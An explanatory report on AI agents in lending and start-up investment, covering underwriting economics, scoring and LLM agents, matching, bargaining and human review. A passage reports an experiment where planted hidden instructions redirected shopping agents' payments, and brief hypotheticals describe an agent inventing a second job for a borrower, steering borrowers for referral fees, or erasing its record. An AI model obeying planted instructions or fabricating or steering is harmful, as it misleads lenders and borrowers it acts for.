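# AI agents in lending and investment: automated underwriting, its risks and the role of human review

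## What underwriting is and which parts an AI agent takes over

Underwriting means judging whether to fund an applicant, how much to provide and on what terms. Banks underwrite mortgages, car loans and credit cards, and investors do a looser version of this when they choose start-ups. Until about 1990, American mortgage officers did most of their underwriting by hand, with a rulebook. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) estimates that about two-thirds of new US mortgages in 2023 went through software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders. Some lenders are now adding AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal for someone over several steps, such as requesting documents, checking them and recommending a decision.

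### Why funders screen

An applicant knows things the lender does not, such as how secure their job is, whether their business is failing or just had one bad month, and how hard they will try to repay. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) shows why charging everyone more to cover losses can backfire when a lender cannot tell good risks from bad.

Their model has projects with the same average return but different risk. Let R be what a project returns, B the amount borrowed, r the interest rate and C the collateral. The borrower ends up with the larger of R − (1 + r)B and −C, and the lender with the smaller of R + C and (1 + r)B. So the owner of a volatile project keeps everything it returns above the repayment and can lose no more than the collateral, while the lender never gets more than the promised sum and gets less when the project does badly.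 When the rate rises, owners of steady projects drop out first, which economists call adverse selection. A higher rate can also push the remaining borrowers towards riskier projects, a form of moral hazard. Past some point, raising the rate lowers the lender's expected return, so a lender with more applicants than money is better off refusing some of them than charging a higher rate.

In early 2018 a Chinese online lender offered borrowing costs roughly 40% lower to a random half of about 11,000 applicants it had already approved. *Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) uses this experiment to estimate that a rate 10 percentage points higher cut take-up by 4.3 points and raised charge-offs (debt the lender writes off) by about 1 point. The experiment cannot show whether charge-offs rose because riskier borrowers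 accepted the higher rate or because the higher rate changed how borrowers behaved afterwards.

An experiment in South Africa separated the effect of borrowers' incentives from the effect of hidden information. A lender mailed 58,000 loan offers at random interest rates, and Karlan and Zinman then had it lower the rate for some of the people who accepted. Comparing borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates isolates the effect of incentives, while comparing those who paid the same rate but accepted different offers shows the effect of who each offer attracted. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of hidden information.

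The theoretical case for adverse selection is therefore stronger than the evidence from these measurements. DeFusco and colleagues estimate that the resulting economic loss is only 0.8% of a typical loan. But their applicants had already passed the lender's screen, so the experiment measures the hidden risk that remains after screening, not what would happen without screening.

The argument also depends on how debt pays out. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, notes later work in which rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sell shares instead of borrowing. Shareholders get part of the upside, so volatility alone is no reason for them to avoid investing. But models with other assumptions produce rationing in equity markets too.

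### One loan and two ways to get it wrong

If a lender earns $800 on a $10,000 loan when the borrower repays and loses $6,000 when the borrower defaults, the expected profit is 800(1 − p) − 6,000p, where p is the chance of default. This is positive only when p is below 800/6,800, or about 11.8%. On average, the loan earns $460 at a 5% chance of default, earns $120 at 10%, and loses $220 at 15%.

A lender can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful approval means funding an applicant who then defaults, which costs the lender $6,000. Wrongful refusal means turning away someone who would have repaid, which costs the lender $800 and leaves the applicant without whatever the loan was for. Because one default wipes out the earnings on seven and a half good loans, a sensible lender refuses many people who would probably have repaid. If it refuses 100 applicants who each have a 15% chance of default,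 it turns away about 85 who would have repaid. The lender also sees every default among the people it funds but never learns how those it refused would have done, a gap that statisticians call selective labels.

The same loan can illustrate adverse selection. Suppose half the applicants have a 5% chance of default and half have 15%, and the lender cannot tell them apart. Funding everyone earns an average of $120 a loan. If the lender raises the price so that a repaid loan earns $1,000, and the safer half go elsewhere, the remaining loans lose an average of $50 each. A lender who could tell the two groups apart would fund only the safer half at the old price and earn an average of $460 a loan.

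The 11.8% threshold applies only to these terms, and other terms give very different thresholds. *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studied a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Its loans averaged about $9,000 at close to 30% interest. Fewer than 40% of borrowers repaid in full, and the company recovered an average of about $1,200 after a default. When it adopted credit scoring in June 2001, profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan.

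Only part of the added profit per loan came from screening out risky borrowers. The company had asked every buyer for at least $600 down; it now asked the riskiest for as much as $1,500, and many of them did not buy. Safer applicants could borrow more and buy better cars, which added about as much profit per loan as the screening did. This evidence compares one firm before and after the change, in a period when the economy slowed, though controlling for local unemployment and house prices changed the result little.

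### Hard and soft information

Lenders use both hard and soft information about applicants, and the difference matters a good deal for automation. *Information* (Liberti and Petersen, 2018) describes hard information as quantitative and as meaning the same thing to whoever receives it. Income and payment history are the usual examples. Soft information, such as an owner's explanation of a bad month to an officer who has known the business for years, depends on context and on the person who gathered it. There is no sharp line between the two, and putting a number on soft information does not make it hard. An officer can rate a borrower's honesty from one to three, but another officer's three may mean something else.

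Hard information lets a lender collect information in one place and make the decision in another. A form can gather the figures, and a distant computer can use them to process many applications at low cost. But the figures leave out detail, so a lender that considers nothing else will refuse some applicants who are good risks.

It is unsettled whether a good score can replace local knowledge. In their 2009 draft, Einav and colleagues found that scoring raised profits at all the car company's dealerships without narrowing the gaps between them. The published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, reports that the gaps did narrow, and suggests that scoring may have substituted for uneven local information. Because the finding reversed between versions, it is weak evidence that scores can replace local knowledge.

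Language models let software use a letter from the owner without first converting it to a number. They still lack what the officer learned from years of dealing with the owner, unless somebody wrote it down.

### The stages of a decision

A funding decision starts with sourcing, in which funder and applicant find each other. The second stage is document collection, which covers the application form, pay slips, bank statements and a credit report. Verification compares the applicant's claims with those documents and with outside records. Next the funder estimates the risk and sets the terms, including the amount, the rate and any collateral or down payment. At approval, the funder commits to providing the money. During monitoring, which lasts as long as the money is outstanding, the funder watches for trouble and acts on it.

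In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. A US lender enters the application data and credit report into Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's automated system, which returns a recommendation and a list of steps needed to complete the file. If the facts change, the lender generally has to update the data and submit again. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* describes a warning message for loans resubmitted an unusually high number of times, because someone may be changing the inputs to get a better result. Early mistakes also carry into later steps, so a risk model given an overstated income will return a precise estimate that doesn't fit the actual borrower.

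### Rules, scoring models and language-model agents

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of automation. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes the "knockout rules" that mortgage officers once applied by hand, such as a maximum ratio of monthly payments to income. In the early 1990s programmers tried to encode these rules and found that the rules could decide only the easy applications. For marginal ones, underwriters weighed a high payment ratio against a large down payment or a strong credit record, and could not easily explain how they did so. The lender Countrywide built a system that copied the decisions of its expert underwriters. But mortgage defaults are rare, so even an expert underwriter sees too few of them to learn what the trade-offs should be.

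This kind of software is designed to follow a policy as consistently as possible. It can check eligibility and approve or refuse applications in clear cases, and its decisions are as good or as bad as the policy.

Scoring models instead start from the outcomes of many past loans. A statistical method finds the combination of inputs that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The resulting model estimates an applicant's chance of default, which a lender can compare with a threshold such as 11.8%. When the mortgage industry built such models, it found that the ratio of payments to income added little predictive power. Foote and colleagues cite a 1996 account of a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and would have spent nearly 45% of it on her mortgage. Many lenders would have refused her, but an automated system led to her approval in three days.

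Replacing rules with statistical predictions affected mortgage lending more than computerizing the process did. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing guidelines, while Freddie Mac's rival system, Loan Prospector, used new statistical rules from the start. Lenders tended to choose the system of the company they already sold loans to, which allowed Johnson and Tzur-Ilan to compare the two systems' effects. Within the same postal areas, lenders that adopted Loan Prospector increased their lending at high multiples of income by about 10% relative to those that adopted Desktop Underwriter. Automation shortened the time from application to closing by only about four days.

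Desktop Underwriter has since become a risk model as well, with eligibility rules around it. *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024) explains that Fannie Mae judges it on whether it ranks riskier loans below safer ones and whether it predicts the right number of bad outcomes. A lender needs both, because a model could rank applicants perfectly and still put every risk at half its true level. The lender in the example above would then fund people with a 20% chance of default, losing an average of $560 on each. Scoring models can take over the risk estimate, inform terms and approval, and help with monitoring once account data is available, but they cannot follow up on a missing bank statement.

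Large language models (LLMs) are general models trained on text, and agents built on them can read documents and recommend decisions without having learned from loan outcomes. *MortarBench* (2026), a test for mortgage agents, treats loan origination largely as checking an applicant's claims against documents and guidelines, and notes that lenders have begun using LLM agents for this work. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype that extracts rules from a lender's written policy and checks each application against them. The prototype flags exceptions and missing information for a reviewer, but the paper concludes that it could not replace a full manual review.

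*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), whose setting appears closer to insurance than to lending, describes a baseline in which a single LLM receives the application and a fixed guidebook and returns a decision. This setup can miss a violation when the decisive fact has to be inferred from several others. An agent can instead look up the relevant rule, check whether the file is complete, consult outside records and recheck its answer.

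General models have done worse at estimating risk. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), a conventional scoring model scored 0.73, while three LLMs with no training on the task scored between 0.61 and 0.67. Those were small open models, far behind the best of 2026, so newer models may score higher. But *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) also found that GPT predicted poorly compared with machine-learning models when it was simply prompted to play the borrower and predict its own repayment. Training on credit data closes much of the gap. *LendNova* (2026) reports a language model built for default prediction that came within 3.63% of an industry baseline on AUC.

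This may not matter much to a lender, because an agent does not have to do the estimating itself. It can collect and check the documents, pass the figures to a scoring model, apply the lender's rules to the result and draft the terms. An agent used this way could take part in every stage from sourcing to monitoring, though whether it should also make the commitment is a separate question.

### Acting for someone else

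A principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. Lenders knew the difficulties of this relationship long before they used software. A loan officer lends the bank's money and can skew a decision for personal gain. Hard rules don't fully prevent this. Liberti and Petersen cite research on a bank whose officers kept entering new values into its scoring system until it approved the loan.

Software earns no commission, but it can still pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a lender tells an agent to keep defaults as low as possible, without mentioning profit. The agent rejects an applicant with an 8% chance of default, although the $10,000 loan would have earned $256 on average. An agent rewarded for closing files quickly might make the opposite mistake and accept weak documents. An agent that works for the borrower serves someone who gains from approval even when the lender does not.

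Fannie Mae supplies Desktop Underwriter, which assesses whether Fannie Mae will buy a loan. This is close to what a lender wants to know, but not identical. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), a result of "Refer with Caution" means that the risk is more than Fannie Mae accepts for loans underwritten through the system. A lender that planned to keep the loan might accept that risk. In the 1990s, lenders could use Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems without seeing the rules inside them, and they had to use the systems to sell certain loans to the two companies.

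The supplier can also change the standard for approval. Fannie Mae adjusted its risk assessment in April 2020 in response to the pandemic, especially for applicants with weaker credit histories, and again in 2022 and 2023 as its view of the housing market changed. A lender that simply followed the recommendations changed its standards on the same dates. Yet Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) leaves the lender to confirm the data and decide whether to approve the loan, and makes it solely responsible for complying with the law.

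## How agents match lenders and investors with applicants

Mortgage brokers match many home buyers with lenders, and start-up founders often rely on introductions from people who already know investors. AI agents can now do parts of this work for either side. A lender's agent looks for applicants who fit the lender's policy, while a borrower's agent looks for lenders likely to approve the loan on good terms.

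Matching has five steps. The funder's agent learns what the funder wants to fund, and the applicant's agent prepares a file. Software ranks the candidates, the two sides agree on terms, and somebody approves the deal.

### Learning criteria and ranking candidates

A bank usually has a written lending policy, but an investor may have only a paragraph on a website and many unstated preferences. Older matching software needed these criteria as fields on a form, while a large language model (LLM) can work from the paragraph itself. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, wrote down which tasks they liked. One liked games and puzzles and refused anything that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required an audio recording. An LLM could rank the site's tasks from a description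 like this, and could reasonably infer that this worker would also avoid video recording. The model's rankings of large sets of tasks were more accurate than people's own rankings of smaller sets.

An agent can still get the criteria wrong because the principal left something out or because the agent misread the instructions. Shahidi and colleagues expect better models to reduce the misreadings but not the omissions. An agent might fill some gaps by looking for patterns in the principal's past choices. This is risky for a lender because a pattern in its past approvals may be a long-standing mistake.

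Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, a blog essay, tests the value of written descriptions in a simulated market where customers hire contractors. Each customer had preferences over six attributes, which the platform had to infer from either a standard form or free text. Free text gave better matches. Most of the gain came from the LLM's ability to extract information from messy writing. Follow-up questions added little, though the authors think different prompts might have made them more useful.

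An applicant's agent collects pay slips and bank statements, fills in the form and drafts the covering letter or pitch. It can also tailor each application to the funder's published criteria at almost no extra cost.

A platform can use text embeddings to rank a thousand pitches against one investment thesis. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual similarity score for two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals (a · b) / (|a| |b|). The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

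Suppose an investor wants to fund medical software, and a toy model represents that goal as the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). It represents a pitch for a hospital scheduling tool as (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a pitch for a restaurant chain as (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so each pitch's score is the dot product of its vector and the investor's. The scheduling tool scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the restaurant chain scores 0.36. Real models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers that have no plain meaning individually, so a founder who ranks low learns little about why.

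An embedding similarity score measures whether two texts are about similar things, so a bad hospital scheduling company can score as well as a good one. A restaurant founder's agent could also raise its score with an investor interested in hospitals by rewriting the pitch around hospital cafeterias, without changing the business. Embeddings are therefore better for making a shortlist than for choosing from it.

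### Negotiating terms

Suppose a borrower would pay up to $1,000 in interest and fees, and the lender would accept $600. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they are bargaining over how to split $400. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the two sides take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes the deal worth less to both. Let b be the fraction of the deal's value left for the borrower after one round of delay, and l the fraction left for the lender. If the lender makes the first offer, its share of the $400 is (1 − b)/(1 − l × b). When b and l are both 0.95, the lender gets about 51%, or $205. If the borrower needs the money quickly and b drops to 0.8, the lender gets about 83%, or $333.

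A borrower in a hurry would therefore do better with an agent that bargains as if it had plenty of time. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that principals often gain by delegating to someone less desperate to agree, and that they can in theory choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human agent's. But if everyone does this, deals can fail. If the borrower and the lender each tell their agent to accept no less than $250 of the $400, the agents won't agree on a loan that both sides wanted.

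Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which LLMs bargained roughly as Rubinstein's model predicts. The model is therefore a reasonable guide when one side is more impatient, but it assumes both sides bargain equally well. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be cheap because software costs almost nothing to copy, unless an agent's quality depends on how much computing it uses. In that case, a lender could spread the cost of a strong negotiating agent over thousands of loans, while a borrower would have to pay for one to get a single loan.

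Once the two sides agree on terms, someone has to commit the money. A lender could let software approve small loans with a low estimated chance of default and send the rest to an employee.

### The case for cheaper matching

Shahidi and colleagues base their case on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that the cost of using markets explains much of how firms and markets are organized. These transaction costs include the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Much of the cost is human labour, and agents could do the same work for very little.

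Agents could make searching easier, for example by asking a hundred lenders when a borrower with a free evening might compare only three. Evaluation would also take people less effort, because an agent can read every document in a file where a busy person would use a rule of thumb. Shahidi and colleagues list start-up funding among the markets where evaluation takes the most effort. Negotiation also gets cheaper, since an agent's time costs only computing, and the agent can start early and keep going.

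Cheap agents could also make better matching methods practical. In deferred acceptance, an algorithm that Gale and Shapley published in 1962, each applicant applies to their first choice. Each funder provisionally holds the best applications it has room for and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and funders can replace an applicant they hold with a better one. The matches become final when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. No applicant and funder would then both prefer each other to what they have, and applicants gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Everybody has to rank a long list of options, which is tedious for a person but easy for an agent. Loans fit this scheme imperfectly because a borrower's ranking of lenders depends on rates that may still be negotiable.

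Agents might also help people ask questions that could count against them. A borrower who asks what happens after a missed payment may look like someone who expects to miss one. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could commit their agents to ask every permitted question, so that asking would reveal nothing. Their own example is a job applicant asking about maternity leave.

These arguments are mostly theoretical, and many economists were wrong when they made a similar prediction that online search would remove most price differences between sellers. Shahidi and colleagues note that the differences largely survived, partly because sellers found new ways to make prices hard to compare. A lender could likewise make its loans hard for a borrower's agent to compare by advertising a low rate and moving the cost into fees.

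### Congestion when applying is nearly free

Shahidi and colleagues also warn that it can be worthwhile for each person to use an agent and still make the market worse for everybody. They point to hiring, where applying now takes so little effort that many firms report several times as many applications as in earlier years.

The same could happen to lenders. Suppose a lender spends $40 reviewing each application, funds half of them and earns $460 on each loan before review costs. With 100 applications, it makes 50 loans and spends $80 on review per loan. If every borrower's agent applies to five lenders instead of one, each lender receives 500 applications. Borrowers still take only one loan each, so the lender still makes about 50 loans but now spends $400 on review per loan. Its profit per loan falls from $380 to $60. A lender could have agents review the applications, which would save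 most of the review cost if the agents are accurate enough.

The effect was more extreme in the Strange Loop Canon simulation. When every customer used an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%. For every 48 requests they had answered before, they now answered 10. Net welfare, the total benefit after costs, fell by 88%. The exact figures mean little outside the simulation because they depend on how many requests a simulated contractor can handle. But the reason for the collapse applies to any market where sending a request takes less effort than answering it.

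Adding prices to the simulation recovered most of the loss. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for some actions or limit them. An application fee would give borrowers a reason to apply only where they have a real chance, though it would be hardest on those short of cash.

### Why polished applications carry less information

A good application used to take effort and skill, so lenders and investors could learn something about the applicant from it, but an agent can now produce one for anybody.

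The lender in the earlier example has 100 applicants. Half are safer and earn it $460 each on average, and half are riskier and lose it $220 each. Suppose 80% of the safer applicants send a clear, complete letter and only 30% of the riskier ones do, because people who are careful with paperwork tend to be careful with money. The lender then gets clear letters from 40 safer and 15 riskier applicants, and funding only those 55 earns it $15,100. It refuses the other 45 because funding them would lose it $3,100 in total.

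Once agents write every letter, all 100 are clear and the lender can no longer use them to choose between applicants. The lender earns $12,000 by funding everyone, $3,100 less than before. However, ten safer applicants whom the lender used to refuse for poor letters now get loans.

Help with writing doesn't always make an application less informative. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic help with job application essays raised hiring rates. One explanation is that clumsy writing can hide a good candidate, and an assistant that states true facts clearly makes the reader's job easier. Such help does harm when the reader was using the writing itself as evidence about the applicant.

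An agent can rewrite a letter but not a genuine payment history, so AI-written applications lead lenders to rely more on hard information again. This hurts applicants who depend on soft information. An agent can now easily write a convincing false explanation for a bad month, so the lender has less reason to believe a true one. Less reliable soft information may hurt investors in young companies more than it hurts lenders, because a new company has little payment history or revenue to check.

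### An experiment with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly from Microsoft, tested what happens when agents represent both buyers and sellers. They simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with customers looking for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Each customer needed particular items and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and got no value from an order that lacked even one of them.

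The customer's benefit was V × F − P. V was the value of having the need met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. F was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 if not, and P was the price paid. If the items cost $10 on average, a suitable restaurant charging $9 gave a benefit of $11, while one charging $7 without the outdoor seating gave −$7. An agent that bought on price alone would often do badly, so agents had to ask questions.

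When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through the results, but the leading commercial models still did better than choosing the cheapest business with the right menu.

Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had to choose from. This is a problem for the transaction-cost argument, which relies on agents making good use of a wide search.

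The agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. In lending, this would favour the fastest lender to reply. An automated lender that answers in seconds could win borrowers from a credit union that charges less but takes two days.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions telling the customer's agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the cheating business. A funder's agent could be manipulated in the same way, since it reads documents that applicants wrote.

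These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may search better and compare more offers. A bigger obstacle to applying the results to credit is that the experiment did not test how to decide whether a customer will repay, which a lender has to do but a restaurant serving anyone who pays does not.

### What mortgage lenders use

By late 2026 some US lenders were running agents on real mortgages. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Vesta raises $30M for AI agents that work on mortgage decisions* that lenders use Vesta's software to process loans worth more than $100 billion a year. Agents and ordinary automated workflows together handle about 40% of the tasks on it, so the agents' own share is smaller. Lenders use the agents to review documents and check data, and some also use them for underwriting decisions. They hope to cut costs, since a US mortgage takes around 40 days to close and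 costs roughly $11,000 to produce, mostly in labour.

According to Vesta's *How lenders are running real loans on AI agents*, lenders usually start with contained work such as refinancing, where most of the data is already available. Staff tell an agent in plain English what to do and when it must pass a loan to a person. Vesta says that an agent could decline a loan on its own, but that most lenders want a person to review every adverse decision.

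Reviewing every refusal makes more sense as protection for applicants, or for the lender against their complaints, than as a way to limit loan losses. A wrongful approval costs far more than a wrongful refusal, so a lender worried about losses would take more care over approvals.

Vesta's other claims are harder to assess. It reports that use of its agents grew by 988% in three months, but gives no starting figure. It also says lenders find agents more accurate than people, but gives no error rates. Some of its customers also have a financial interest in its success. Three lenders that use the software invested in its October 2026 funding round, and Pennymac (2025), the first large mortgage lender to go live on the platform, had already bought a minority stake.

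Outside tests show weaker results. *MortarBench* tests models on tasks such as matching payroll deposits to an employer's records. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly the right answer 77.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 76.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 51.4%. If a file needed ten such checks and the errors were independent, a model that was right 77% of the time would get all ten right only about 7% of the time. Models missed relevant transactions and included irrelevant ones, and Gemini treated every wire transfer as international. When asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, models flagged 77% of those with non-English names attached and 13.3% of those with English names.

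In the test, the models worked roughly as if someone had pasted a loan file into a chatbot. Vesta's chief executive, Mike Yu, says the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the company's agents practical because it could follow a lender's instructions through long tasks. So a low score on the benchmark does not show that a well-configured agent would fail at the same work. But the researchers' own method for improving accuracy reached only 80.5%, and they developed the benchmark with a mortgage technology company, which had little reason to make agents look bad. A lender would be unwise to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without testing the agent on the lender's own files.

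PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes MAYA, an agent from the software company Tavant, which can produce a pre-approval letter for a home buyer when an estate agent asks for one. Tavant's platform supports more than 400,000 borrowers, and applications to refinance take 33% less time. The platform also handles more than 80% of routine inquiries without involving the lender's staff. That figure measures staff time saved and doesn't show how many borrowers got a correct answer.

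Business lenders can buy similar tools. Stanciuc (2026) reports that CarbonAI's agents underwrite commercial property loans (*CarbonAI raises $12M to automate commercial real estate underwriting with AI agents*).

Agents that work for borrowers are further behind. FICO's *Your Customer’s AI Agents Are Coming* predicts that customers' agents will shop for loans, negotiate terms and switch providers in seconds. FICO sells software to banks and wrote the paper to persuade them to prepare, so the paper is better evidence of what vendors hope to sell than of what borrowers do.

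### Boardy and the start-up matchmakers

Boardy is a chatbot that interviews start-up founders for about 30 minutes and introduces them to investors, customers or possible hires. In *Would You Trust AI To Help Raise Your Round?* (2026), Konrad reports that Boardy's founder, Andrew D'Souza, wrote posts describing the chatbot as having decided to raise its own investment fund, which supposedly attracted $300 million of interest. According to disclaimers attached to the posts, however, D'Souza has the final say on every deal. The fund will share its profits with human scouts.

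Boardy automates sourcing and part of the ranking, but a person still makes the investment decision. D'Souza has also described it more modestly, comparing it to an angel investor who sees many deals, shares them with others and tries to join some.

Investors have also built simpler tools. Konrad reports that one, a side project of the investor Jason Lemkin, had analysed nearly 3,000 pitch decks and made more than 800 introductions. The number of founders who raised money from someone they met this way would be a better measure of its success, because an agent can make introductions with almost no effort.

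### Who pays the agent

A borrower's agent may come from a company that earns more when the borrower chooses a particular lender. Suppose lender A pays a comparison service $300 for each customer and lender B pays $50. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $170 more at A's rate of 11% than at B's 10%. The service earns $250 more by recommending A, and the borrower may never notice the extra $170.

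The agent could do this without lying, for example by contacting A first or leaving B off the list. If it behaved like the agents in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which mostly took the first offer to arrive, controlling the order of replies would be nearly enough to determine the outcome.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. The platform's agent is easier to use and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer people towards what the platform prefers and make it harder for them to leave. A borrower's own agent can compare several platforms, though a platform may restrict its access. Bringing an agent does not remove the conflict of interest if the agent's supplier depends on advertising or referral fees. Shahidi and colleagues think agents may well be free to use and funded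 by advertising, as search engines are.

Steering also affects people who never use the agent. Hadfield and Koh explain that random mistakes by many shopping agents tend to cancel out in a large market, but a shared bias towards certain marketplaces does not. If most borrowers' agents favoured the same few lenders, those lenders could charge more without losing customers, and a cheaper rival would have little reason to cut its rates further.

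### Identity, records and liability

A lender that receives 500 applications from agents needs to know that 500 real people are behind them. It also needs to know whom to hold responsible if an agent overstates an applicant's income. Hadfield and Koh argue that markets rely on legal identity and registration for people and companies, and that AI agents lack comparable arrangements.

One way to assign liability for what agents do is to register each one to a person or company that is legally accountable for all its actions. This is simple, but the law seldom holds people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent. If a borrower tells an agent to find the cheapest loan and it invents a second job to get a better rate, the borrower may have had no way of knowing. The alternative is to let people sue the agent itself, as they can sue a company. The agent would then need assets that a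 court could seize to pay damages.

Records of past behaviour would help lenders avoid agents that had submitted false documents. Hadfield and Koh point out that permanent records also have drawbacks. One accidental breach could shut an agent out, or everyone could turn to the few agents with long, clean histories. Without good safeguards, an agent might also be able to erase or falsify its record. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in fields such as finance may need something like an occupational licence, with special training and tests before they can take part, but leave open who should issue it.

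Yu told reporters that lenders remain accountable for underwriting whatever software they use, and that Vesta logs every action its agents take and the reasoning behind it. An examiner can use such a log to reconstruct how a lender's agent handled a loan, but not what a borrower's own agent did before it submitted the application.

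## Three views on who should make the funding decision

Software can find an applicant, check the file and draft the terms, but a person or an algorithm must then decide whether to commit the money. Some lenders and researchers want an algorithm to make nearly all of these decisions, while others want it only to make recommendations to a person who decides. Critics of both arrangements, including several legal and policy scholars, think reviewing applications one at a time is a weak safeguard. They would put more effort into testing and auditing the lender's whole system.

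### Let the algorithm decide

The case for automation starts with the weaknesses of human underwriters. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), which compares human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans, emphasises people's limited capacity for analysing complex problems and their agency conflicts, such as a loan officer's temptation to skew a decision for personal gain. A lender can forbid favours to friends or to car dealers who bring in business, but an officer with discretion can usually find a respectable reason for granting one.

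Honest officers can still be inconsistent. Suppose an officer's estimates of default are right on average, but each is five percentage points too high or too low. On the $10,000 loan from earlier, which breaks even at an 11.8% chance of default, an applicant with a true 9% chance is worth $188 to the lender, but half the time the officer estimates 14% and refuses. An applicant with a true 14% chance would lose the lender $152, but half the time the officer estimates 9% and approves. If the lender gets equal numbers of each, the inconsistency costs it an average of $85 an application. A scoring model can be wrong too, but it gives identical files the same score, so the lender can compare its predictions with repayments and correct an error for all applicants at once.

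Upstart, an American company whose models banks and credit unions use for consumer loans, applies this view. It reports that more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* gives the share as 91% for the third quarter of 2025. On that quarter's earnings call, Upstart (2025) contrasted its record of more than $50 billion in AI-powered loans with that of older firms, whose executives "continue to ponder" using AI in credit. The automation figure covers loans made through Upstart's platform, so it leaves out the applicants it turned away and doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

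People would still handle exceptions, such as a possible fraud or a file with contradictory records. The argument works only if these exceptions stay rare, because an officer who can reopen any case brings the old problems back. But Jansen and colleagues acknowledged in a 2021 presentation that complete automation "risks the loss of human expertise". A lender whose staff see only a few odd files a week may have nobody able to take over when the model fails.

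### Let a person decide, with the algorithm's advice

Many lenders have not automated that far. Khoei finds this puzzling, given the advantages research attributes to automation, and asks why some lenders still rely mainly on people.

*The Value of Man in AI Man*, a paper on small-business lending, cites suggestive evidence that human expertise remains valuable when a decision depends on soft information. For example, a loan officer can phone an owner about a bad month and ask for proof of the explanation. An LLM agent could now make the same call, so the argument for human expertise increasingly depends on whether an experienced officer learns more from the answer than the agent does.

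People may also catch the algorithm's mistakes. Tian Lu, who studies lending at Arizona State University, argues in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that officers should override its recommendation only in a few cases and for an identifiable reason. One such reason is that the factors behind a recommendation contradict each other, as when software recommends refusal but lists a clean payment history and low debts as its main grounds. Lu wants lenders to base routine decisions on the algorithm, set rules for when officers may override it, and regularly review how the overrides turned out. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested a slider that lets lenders apply their own judgment by adjusting a machine-generated credit score.

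An accurate prediction also does not fully determine whether to make a loan. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, use the example of government home-improvement loans, which have to limit defaults but also support people on low incomes. At a 13% chance of default, the $10,000 loan loses $84 on average. A commercial lender should refuse it, but a public programme might accept the loss so that a family can repair its roof. People therefore have to choose the goal, but they may not have to decide each application, because the programme could set a higher limit on default risk once and let software apply it.

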